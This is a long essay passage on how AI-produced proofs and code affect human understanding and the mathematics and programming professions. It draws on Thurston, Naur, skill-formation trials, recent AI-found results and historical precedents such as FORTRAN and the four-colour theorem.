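Restricting entry earns insiders money when they can sell something that outsiders then can't. An open-source maintainer who shuts out strangers doesn't earn more, because the software is free and anyone can fork it. The project also loses free labour and possible successors. Maintainers gain time, and some gain a quieter project run the way they like. So quality and workload explain most open-source rules better than self-interest does. The rules are nevertheless getting harder on newcomers, because maintainers can now check a person's record more easily than the origin of their code.

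Mathematicians have more to gain from restricting entry, because permanent posts and prizes are scarce. Most of the rules they have adopted, such as disclosure and responsibility for errors, apply to professors and students alike and allow AI-assisted work. But Weinreich has proposed reserving posts for people who don't use AI, and Chu has proposed sending machine mathematics to separate journals. Both rules would apply even to proofs that Lean had checked, so neither depends on whether the work contains errors, and both would raise the value of skills that established mathematicians already have.

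That is closure by the predictions above. It would keep someone like Price out of the main journals even when the proof was right. Under Weinreich's co-ownership proposal, Price could get in on the same terms as a professor by explaining the proof fully. Chu and Weinreich would answer that they want to protect mathematicians' understanding, not their salaries. That defence works only if relying on machines damages understanding in a way that a demanding oral examination could not prevent.

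## Is understanding lost when a machine does the work?

Chu and Weinreich want to treat even correct machine proofs differently from human ones, because they think a mathematician's main product is understanding. Programmers have a similar argument about code. Both arguments go back to essays written long before models could write proofs or programs.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, argued that mathematicians' real work is finding ways for people to understand mathematics. He rejected the popular picture of mathematicians as people who start from axioms and turn out theorems.

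Thurston's first premise is that people want understanding more than answers. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map. The proof was very controversial. Thurston thought this was because mathematicians wanted a proof they could understand, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

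He also argues that a formal statement captures only part of what someone understands. You can think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, as a speed at one instant, or as what you see when you magnify the curve more and more. These are different ways of thinking, but the differences start to vanish once someone writes an exact definition.

Finally, he holds that understanding exists mainly in groups of people who talk to each other, and that their papers are secondary. Specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, though the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and 15 or 20 pages to write up.

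He concludes that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly. Even if one person could prove all the theorems a field was heading towards, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them".

Thurston had a personal stake in this. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics. He never fully published the proof in question. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that he had steered the discussion away from the need to get proofs into the written record. Lean can now record every step of a proof, so that part of the dispute matters less than it did, but someone can read the whole record and still not see why the theorem is true.

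### Naur on what programmers produce

Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, makes a similar argument about software:

1. The world changes, so programmers have to keep changing their programs.
2. To change a program well, a programmer must know why each part is the way it is, and see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. Nobody can write all of this knowledge down, because no set of rules covers which resemblances matter, just as none covers how we recognise a face.
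4. The main product of programming is therefore the programmers' own grasp of the program, which Naur calls its theory. The code and the documentation are secondary.

Naur's best evidence is the story of a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend. The second group had the code, full documentation and a lot of written discussion of the design, but in several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

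Naur thought a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. He argued that a new team should usually throw the old code away and start again, and that employers should stop treating programmers as easily replaceable.

Coding agents challenge the third premise. An agent can read a large program quickly and often change it successfully, which Naur thought required a person who already understood it. But an agent can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. For example, a payroll program might round overtime up to the next quarter of an hour at one factory because a manager once promised this to the staff. If the code doesn't mention the promise, an agent could remove the rounding as an inconsistency, pass every test and still underpay people. A programmer who remembered the promise would leave the rounding alone, and so would an agent if somebody had written the reason beside the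 code. This suggests that Naur underestimated how useful good notes could be.

### Programs that nobody understands

Thurston and Naur agree that documents are secondary and that newcomers learn mainly from people who already understand the work. Naur compares learning a program to learning a musical instrument, which takes practice under supervision. Zig's maintainers rely on a similar idea when they review beginners' patches.

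The parallel fails for people who only use the product. Naur accepts that a dead program can keep producing useful results. The factory's staff get their wages whether or not anyone understands the payroll program, and the owner has a problem only when somebody has to change it. For Thurston, a theorem that nobody understands has missed its main purpose, even though it will never need maintenance.

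An employer can therefore reasonably accept code that nobody understands in a tool it will use for a month, but not in a payment system it will use for twenty years. Naur's argument also depends on how good agents are. If agents could maintain large programs for decades without anyone understanding the code, employers would have little practical reason to want people to understand it. Better machines don't weaken Thurston's argument in the same way, because he thinks human understanding is the goal.

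### What people learn when AI helps

Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic ran a randomised trial in 2026 with 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who could use AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the task significantly faster. The gap in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average developer in the AI group did worse than about 77% of those who worked without it.

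Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares Shen and Tamkin's trial with one by Fan and colleagues on essay writing, one by Contractor and Reyes, and a group of trials with 1,222 participants in total.

| Trial | People | Later result without AI | Differences in how people worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | 17% lower | Those who delegated to AI scored lowest |
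| Fan and colleagues | 117 | No detectable difference in knowledge gained | The AI group monitored their own work less |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher | Those who asked for explanations gained most |
| Group of trials | 1,222 | About 0.42 standard deviations lower | The harm was mostly among those who asked for solutions, not hints |

The trials differ on whether access to AI helps or harms learning on average, but in three of the four rows people learned more when they asked for explanations or hints, or otherwise stayed engaged, than when they had AI do the work. Staying engaged plausibly caused the extra learning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomised access to AI, not how people used it. If tired or uninterested participants delegate more and also learn less, delegation will look harmful even if it has no effect on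 learning. A better trial would randomly assign some people to ask only for explanations and others to ask only for finished code.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness, because people who were worse at its logic puzzles may have asked for AI help more often. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, a gap of 11%. People also did better with AI than they did afterwards without it, so an employer who judges a junior programmer by AI-assisted output could overestimate what the programmer can do alone.

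All of these studies measure learning over a short period, so they can't show how several years of delegating to AI would affect a programmer who already knows the job. Karpathy worried about this when he noticed his own skills slipping.

### How people made sense of the Jacobian counterexample

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that AI systems don't explain their answers. That was true of the counterexample Levent Alpöge posted in July, which was a bare formula. The conjecture is, roughly, that if you can undo a polynomial map near every point, you can undo it everywhere. The formula gives a map that you can undo near every point but that sends three different points to the same place.

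The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their computer-checked verification to 20 July in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. It was much harder to see why the formula worked. About 1,300 coefficients had to be zero, and Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this looked like a miracle.

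People found an explanation almost at once. Alpöge had posted the formula on 19 July, and Andy Jiang explained it geometrically a day later, also with the help of AI, according to van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. On 21 July Tao published a version that relies mostly on factoring polynomials. Take the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). There are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one:

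(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

If a map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, three different pairs give the same cubic, so you can't tell from the cubic which pair you started with. But if you change the cubic slightly, its roots move only slightly, and you can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor, so you can undo the map locally.

Tao also had to fix the scale of the factors and cut the problem down to three dimensions in a way that left an ordinary three-dimensional space. He could check by calculation that one kind of cut worked, but said he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In August, van Dobben de Bruyn, working without AI, proved a general theorem that identifies exactly which cuts work. Mathematicians also found a scheme that gives the formula as its first case (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian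 conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026) and a more elementary way to reach the formula (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

In this case, the lack of an explanation from the machine did little harm, because mathematicians had a good one within two days and a general theorem within weeks. AI helped with some of this work. Tao, for example, used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations.

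### Two AI proofs that experts simplified

An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture and gave a full argument. Nine mathematicians published a shorter version the same month (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). Erdős had placed his points on a square grid, which corresponds to a simple system of numbers. The model instead used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Its proof needed several prime numbers to behave in a particular way in each system, and Will Sawin realised after reading it that one was enough.

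Thomas Bloom asked whether the counterexample had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory has much more to offer this kind of geometry than they had suspected, but it didn't produce the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts could have found the counterexample themselves if they had put as much time into looking for one, but they had no particular reason to look.

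Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did similar work on an algorithm that Claude had discovered. Among the problems it solves is 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that nobody could do substantially better. The algorithm in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that is roughly 1% fewer steps, ignoring the method's other overheads, so hardly anyone will use it to save time.

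The value of Claude's algorithm is almost entirely in what it taught people. Claude adapted a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers so that it skips work on entries nobody needs. The two authors had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed. They then simplified, strengthened and extended Claude's algorithm. For years, researchers had shown that other problems were probably hard by proving that a fast method for them would also give one for 3SUM or a related problem. Some of those links now work in the other direction, so the new algorithm gives faster methods for a list of other problems. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

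These are favourable cases, because all three results were famous and experts wanted to understand them. The unit distance argument is also only a few pages long, and Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks this made people more willing to check it. If each of the 372 groups of papers in OpenAI's October release needed nine experts, the whole release would need about 3,300 contributions. Mathematicians could perhaps manage this once, but not every few months.

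Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems so quickly about foliations, a topic in geometry, that colleagues advised students to stay out of the field. Within a couple of years, people were leaving in large numbers, although many interesting questions remained. He blamed this partly on his papers, which outsiders found hard to follow, and partly on how little credit seemed to be left for anyone else. By the 1990s, he thought few mathematicians understood what specialists had known back then. Thurston had this effect alone and by accident, so a lab that releases hundreds of papers in a day could do the same to several fields at once.

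### The dispute over machine formalisation

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argues that mathematicians rewarded theorems because proving a hard one was good evidence that someone had found a new concept. Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, uses his own career as an example. He became known for settling a classical conjecture, but thinks his better work was a definition behind it, which appeared in a paper he never submitted to a journal. AI can now prove a hard theorem without finding a new concept.

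He applies this to the Lean proof of Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems that the company Math Inc. finished by itself. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, and he objects that nobody can build on it. Ordinary code is useful if it runs well, but people use a Lean proof mainly to help formalise other mathematics. Somebody first has to turn it into general definitions and lemmas that fit the shared library, a process Alex Kontorovich calls "canonization". This work is slow and earns little credit once a company has announced that it finished first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalisation, therefore expects AI companies to turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland", and advises young people to choose less glamorous projects.

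Bessis admits that proofs nobody can follow may still have considerable value, and that some, such as the proof of the four-colour theorem, predate AI. He expects formal mathematics to split into a readable layer and one he calls "Mathslop". He also imagined an AI lab producing a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis 2 million lines long, and though he didn't expect exactly that to happen, the actual proof in November was more than eight times as long.

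Supporters of machine formalisation can reply that a Lean proof is a good starting point for an explanation, because no step is missing. A model could translate the proof back into ordinary mathematics at whatever level of detail a reader wants, and use Lean to check its explanation of each step. Thurston himself expected formalisation to "help simplify and clarify mathematics". The Jacobian case supports this reply, since people worked out an explanation from a formula that contained no argument.

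But length makes a difference. The formula fits in a social media post, while *Beyond the Library* (2026) used 14,831 lines of Lean for the unit distance result, and another team used about 33,000. The human version takes a few pages. Somebody has to find the few ideas that matter among all those lines, and a step-by-step translation could be readable without doing this. Translation also wouldn't make the proof fit the shared library, and poor fit is the most common complaint from people who maintain formal mathematics. The reply would be much stronger if a specialist who had learned the Riemann proof only from such a translation could lecture on its central idea and answer questions.

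### Relying on what other people understand

Adopters also point out that professionals already depend on much that they don't understand. Few programmers could explain how their compiler works. Thurston says that mathematicians don't have to read every paper they cite, and that some well-known results may have no written source at all. If that has never been a problem, it is hard to see why relying on a machine's proof would be one.

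When people rely on work they don't understand, somebody else usually does understand it. As a student, Thurston was suspicious of results that everyone quoted without proof, but he found that when he asked, people could explain them or send him to someone who could. A programmer who finds a fault in a compiler built with LLVM can likewise ask its maintainers. But there is no such person to ask about a program that an agent wrote and nobody has studied.

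An adopter could reply that you can ask the AI to explain the result. Dana Moshkovitz did this when she couldn't follow the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and it helped. This seems a good reply as long as people do ask, because someone who follows the explanation understands the result and can teach it to others. But the reply doesn't cover a programmer who accepts the code, or a mathematician who cites the theorem, without asking why it works. People have always used each other's work this way too, but the person who produced it normally understood it.

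## Do earlier automations of programming and proof predict this one?

Adopters of AI often argue that programmers once distrusted compilers and mathematicians once distrusted computer proofs, but both came to accept them and both professions grew. Linus Torvalds was using this argument when he joked that developers should give up compilers too. The blogger Vivek Haldar also compares AI to compilers, writing that handing control to a compiler "felt risky" and that experts feared easier programming would make them less necessary.

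### How programmers received "automatic programming"

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote machine instructions one by one, often as numbers in base 8. Grace Hopper, a mathematician working on the UNIVAC computer, had a compiler running by May 1952. It copied ready-made code from a library and joined it into a program. She took 200 copies of a paper about it to a conference and carried about 100 home. In her *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled people telling her that computers could only do arithmetic and lacked the imagination to write programs. She answered that she could make a computer do anything she could "completely define".

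John Backus, who led the IBM team that created the programming language FORTRAN, was harsher about his colleagues. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) called them a priesthood "guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed help with clerical drudgery but derided any plan to let more people program. Two MIT researchers had a compiler for algebraic formulas running by January 1954, but hardly anyone mentioned it in print.

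The sceptics had good reasons, though. Backus (1981) acknowledges in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that earlier systems made programs run five or ten times slower, and that some promoters credited them with almost human understanding. His own team promised customers a compiler within about six months and took more than two years. It also predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus also misremembered where he got the idea of using algebraic notation. For years he credited the MIT compiler, until a letter he had written in 1954 showed otherwise.

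IBM had a strong financial motive to persist. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the machine did, and debugging used a quarter to a half of the machine's time. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the machine's time, programming and debugging made up 75% of the combined cost.

FORTRAN came out in April 1957, and the code it produced ran about as fast as good handwritten code. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first output was wrong, but he traced the error to one statement and fixed it. He estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days and wouldn't have made the program appreciably faster. The developers picked this example themselves, but by autumn 1958 customers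 were using FORTRAN to produce more than half the instructions for the roughly 66 IBM computers it ran on.

Hopper and Backus describe disbelief and professional pride much more than fear of losing work. The sceptics of the 1950s thought a machine couldn't do the job well, and FORTRAN proved them wrong. Many people who refuse to use AI today accept that it can write code and prove theorems but object to the consequences, so FORTRAN's success is not evidence against their position.

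### What happened to the number of programmers

The US census of 1950 had no category for programmers. The 1970 census counted about 160,000, and by 2024 the country had about 1.8 million programmers and software developers. That is roughly an elevenfold increase, though the comparison is rough because the categories have changed.

It is far less clear how much compilers contributed, because computers also became much cheaper and faster. Hopper's first machine did three additions a second and UNIVAC did 3,000, but she said programmers "had not accelerated in an equal degree". Compilers therefore relieved a shortage of programs that was already holding computing back.

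Growth in the profession also didn't protect every job within it. In the 1940s, Hopper and her colleagues called themselves "coders". On some projects, a coder only turned somebody else's plan into machine instructions, and that job largely disappeared. People called "computers", who did calculations by hand, lost their occupation altogether. Adopters who cite the growth in programming jobs after 1957 have picked one of the precedents that turned out well.

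Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London likens academics who stay sceptical of AI to John Henry, the American folk hero who worked himself to death racing a steam drill, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But steam drills replaced the men who drilled by hand, including those who adapted willingly.

### From the four-colour theorem to the Kepler conjecture

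Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem worked roughly like this:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. That map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 local arrangements of countries.
3. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a colouring of a smaller map would give a four-colouring of the whole map. The smaller map needs only four colours, so the supposed five-colour map can't exist.

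The computer checks in the proof of the four-color theorem took more than 1,000 hours. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody could do this with the computer's part. Tymoczko didn't reject the theorem, but he argued that accepting it meant allowing something like experimental evidence into mathematics.

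Mathematicians have also accepted human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, that have much the same problem. The mathematician Brian Davies, quoted in The Engineer's *The loss of certainty*, pointed out that nobody had ever written that proof down in full, and the experts who understood its structure were retiring or dying. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, so mathematicians no longer had to trust the original programs.

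Thomas Hales met the same objection from referees. In 1998 he announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with some three gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who after four years said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of it. The journal published it in 2005. Hales had already started a project in 2003 to verify the proof formally. He expected this to take 20 years, but he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

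Formal verification resolved the doubts about correctness, but not Thurston's complaint that mathematicians wanted a proof they could understand. Neither episode shows what happens to the profession when machines routinely prove theorems. Computers helped with a few unusual problems, and most mathematicians could ignore them for a whole career, so the survival of mathematics jobs after 1976 is weak evidence about jobs after 2026.

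### Gowers's short golden age

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, made a more relevant prediction in 2000. According to The Decoder, he imagined a golden age in which computers did the boring parts of research and people supplied the deeper ideas, but thought it "unlikely to last for long". He expected that within a century computers would be good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure mathematics completely. *Mathematics is not rational really*, an essay on the blog Silicon Reckoner, notes that Gowers considered this future very likely but wasn't particularly happy about it.

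In *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (April 2026), Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that "we are now entering this golden age". They were studying networks of acquaintances. In one example, five people form a ring and each knows only their two neighbours. No three of them all know each other, and no three are all strangers, but adding or removing any one link creates such a trio. By 1982, mathematicians knew of only four networks with this property, counting those with larger groups in place of trios, and two mathematicians asked whether there were more. The Carnegie Mellon team proved that there are infinitely many.

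The researchers chose the problem and used conventional search software to find small examples. ChatGPT then wrote code that found seven larger ones and worked out a pattern that fitted all nine examples in the series, while the researchers encouraged its more promising ideas. It couldn't prove that the pattern always worked, but a later version did so with essentially no human guidance, and other AI systems turned the proof into more than 1,000 lines of Lean. Because the AI did much more than the boring parts, the project looks more like the change Gowers thought would end his golden age than like the golden age itself.

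Gowers has mixed feelings now that this is happening. ChatGPT has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he expects AI to become better than people at solving problems, posing them and building theories, perhaps within two or three years, though he hopes people will "get lucky" and have longer. Gowers (2026) added in September, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, that his research group had been studying how people prove theorems in order to teach computers to do it. Language models learned to do it without those insights, which removed one of the group's main motives.

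His greatest worry is that mathematical culture could die. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the papers would survive, but reviving the tradition would take decades. He fears a similar outcome if AI leaves people with no reason to spend years becoming experts. As one remedy, he suggests giving most of the credit to whoever explains a machine's proof well, but he also asks why a future AI couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader.

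Chess is another precedent for a short golden age. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) compares September's events to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. For some years afterwards, people working with computers could beat computers playing alone, and two amateurs with three computers won an open tournament in 2005. Chess programs then improved until human help added little.

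### Steps and choices

In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) listed six stages in solving any problem by computer, and said the computer couldn't help with the first. A rough way to compare FORTRAN with a coding agent is by which of these stages each handles, though the agent's share varies by task.

| Stage | Who did it with FORTRAN | Who does it with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
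| Analysis (deciding what to compute and by what method) | People | People, with increasing help from AI |
| Programming (planning the steps) | People | Mostly AI |
| Coding (writing the instructions) | Compiler | AI and compiler |
| Debugging | People | Mostly AI |
| Running the program | Computer | Computer |
| Evaluating the results | People | People, with help from AI |

The FORTRAN compiler translated steps that a programmer had fully specified, and it had to preserve their meaning. It sometimes rearranged code in ways that astonished its creators, but the person who had written that part of the compiler could explain the result. A coding agent can start from a request that leaves most of the details open and fill them in itself. If the online shop's programmer forgets to say when the 30-minute cancellation period begins, the agent may pick a time.

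Proof has changed similarly. Appel and Haken devised the argument and told the computer what to check, and Hales's formal verification started from a proof people had written. Etingof and Gerovitch say a model can now produce a decent new result within an hour with little or no human intervention.

Adopters can fairly reply that programmers in 1954 also thought the work they were about to lose required human inventiveness. Once compilers could do that work, it looked routine, and programmers found more interesting things to do. Perhaps mathematicians will come to see proving theorems the same way. But programmers could move on to planning and analysis because no machine of the time could do either. AI is getting better at those tasks too, so people who move on to them may soon see them automated as well.

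### What would make the analogy hold

For programmers' employment to grow again, demand for their work has to grow faster than their productivity. If output per programmer doubles over 20 years, demand has to grow by about 3.5% a year to keep up, compared with about 41% a year if output doubles in two years. Customers need time to think of new uses for software, find the money and change how they work, so the speed of AI's progress matters as much as its eventual size. Conditions were favourable in the 1950s because there were already fast computers that needed programs. In 2026 developers are releasing more apps, but people aren't using new apps more.

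In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon (2026) is optimistic about demand in every industry and concludes that there won't be enough people for all the jobs that need doing. The world has plenty of unmet needs, but an employer will hire a person to meet them only if an AI can't do the work as well for less.

That is why new tasks matter as well as demand. After FORTRAN, people built operating systems, databases and better languages, and could spend whole careers on them. A new task offers less security if AI takes it over after two years. A doctorate usually takes about five years, and Gowers thinks AI might overtake mathematicians in two or three.

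Mathematicians won't run out of questions. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) argues that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. This is convincing about the supply of questions, but chemists still had work after the periodic table because only people could do it. In *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, Maggi (2026) describes a "dark age" in which scientific output soars at first while independent human research declines. FORTRAN is not a precedent for this, because writing more programs still required more programmers.

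For mathematicians, the analogy depends mainly on whether universities and the public will pay people to understand mathematics that machines can produce. Braverman dislikes the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it implies that mathematicians can only watch. They do have some influence over what happens, although they don't control the funding.
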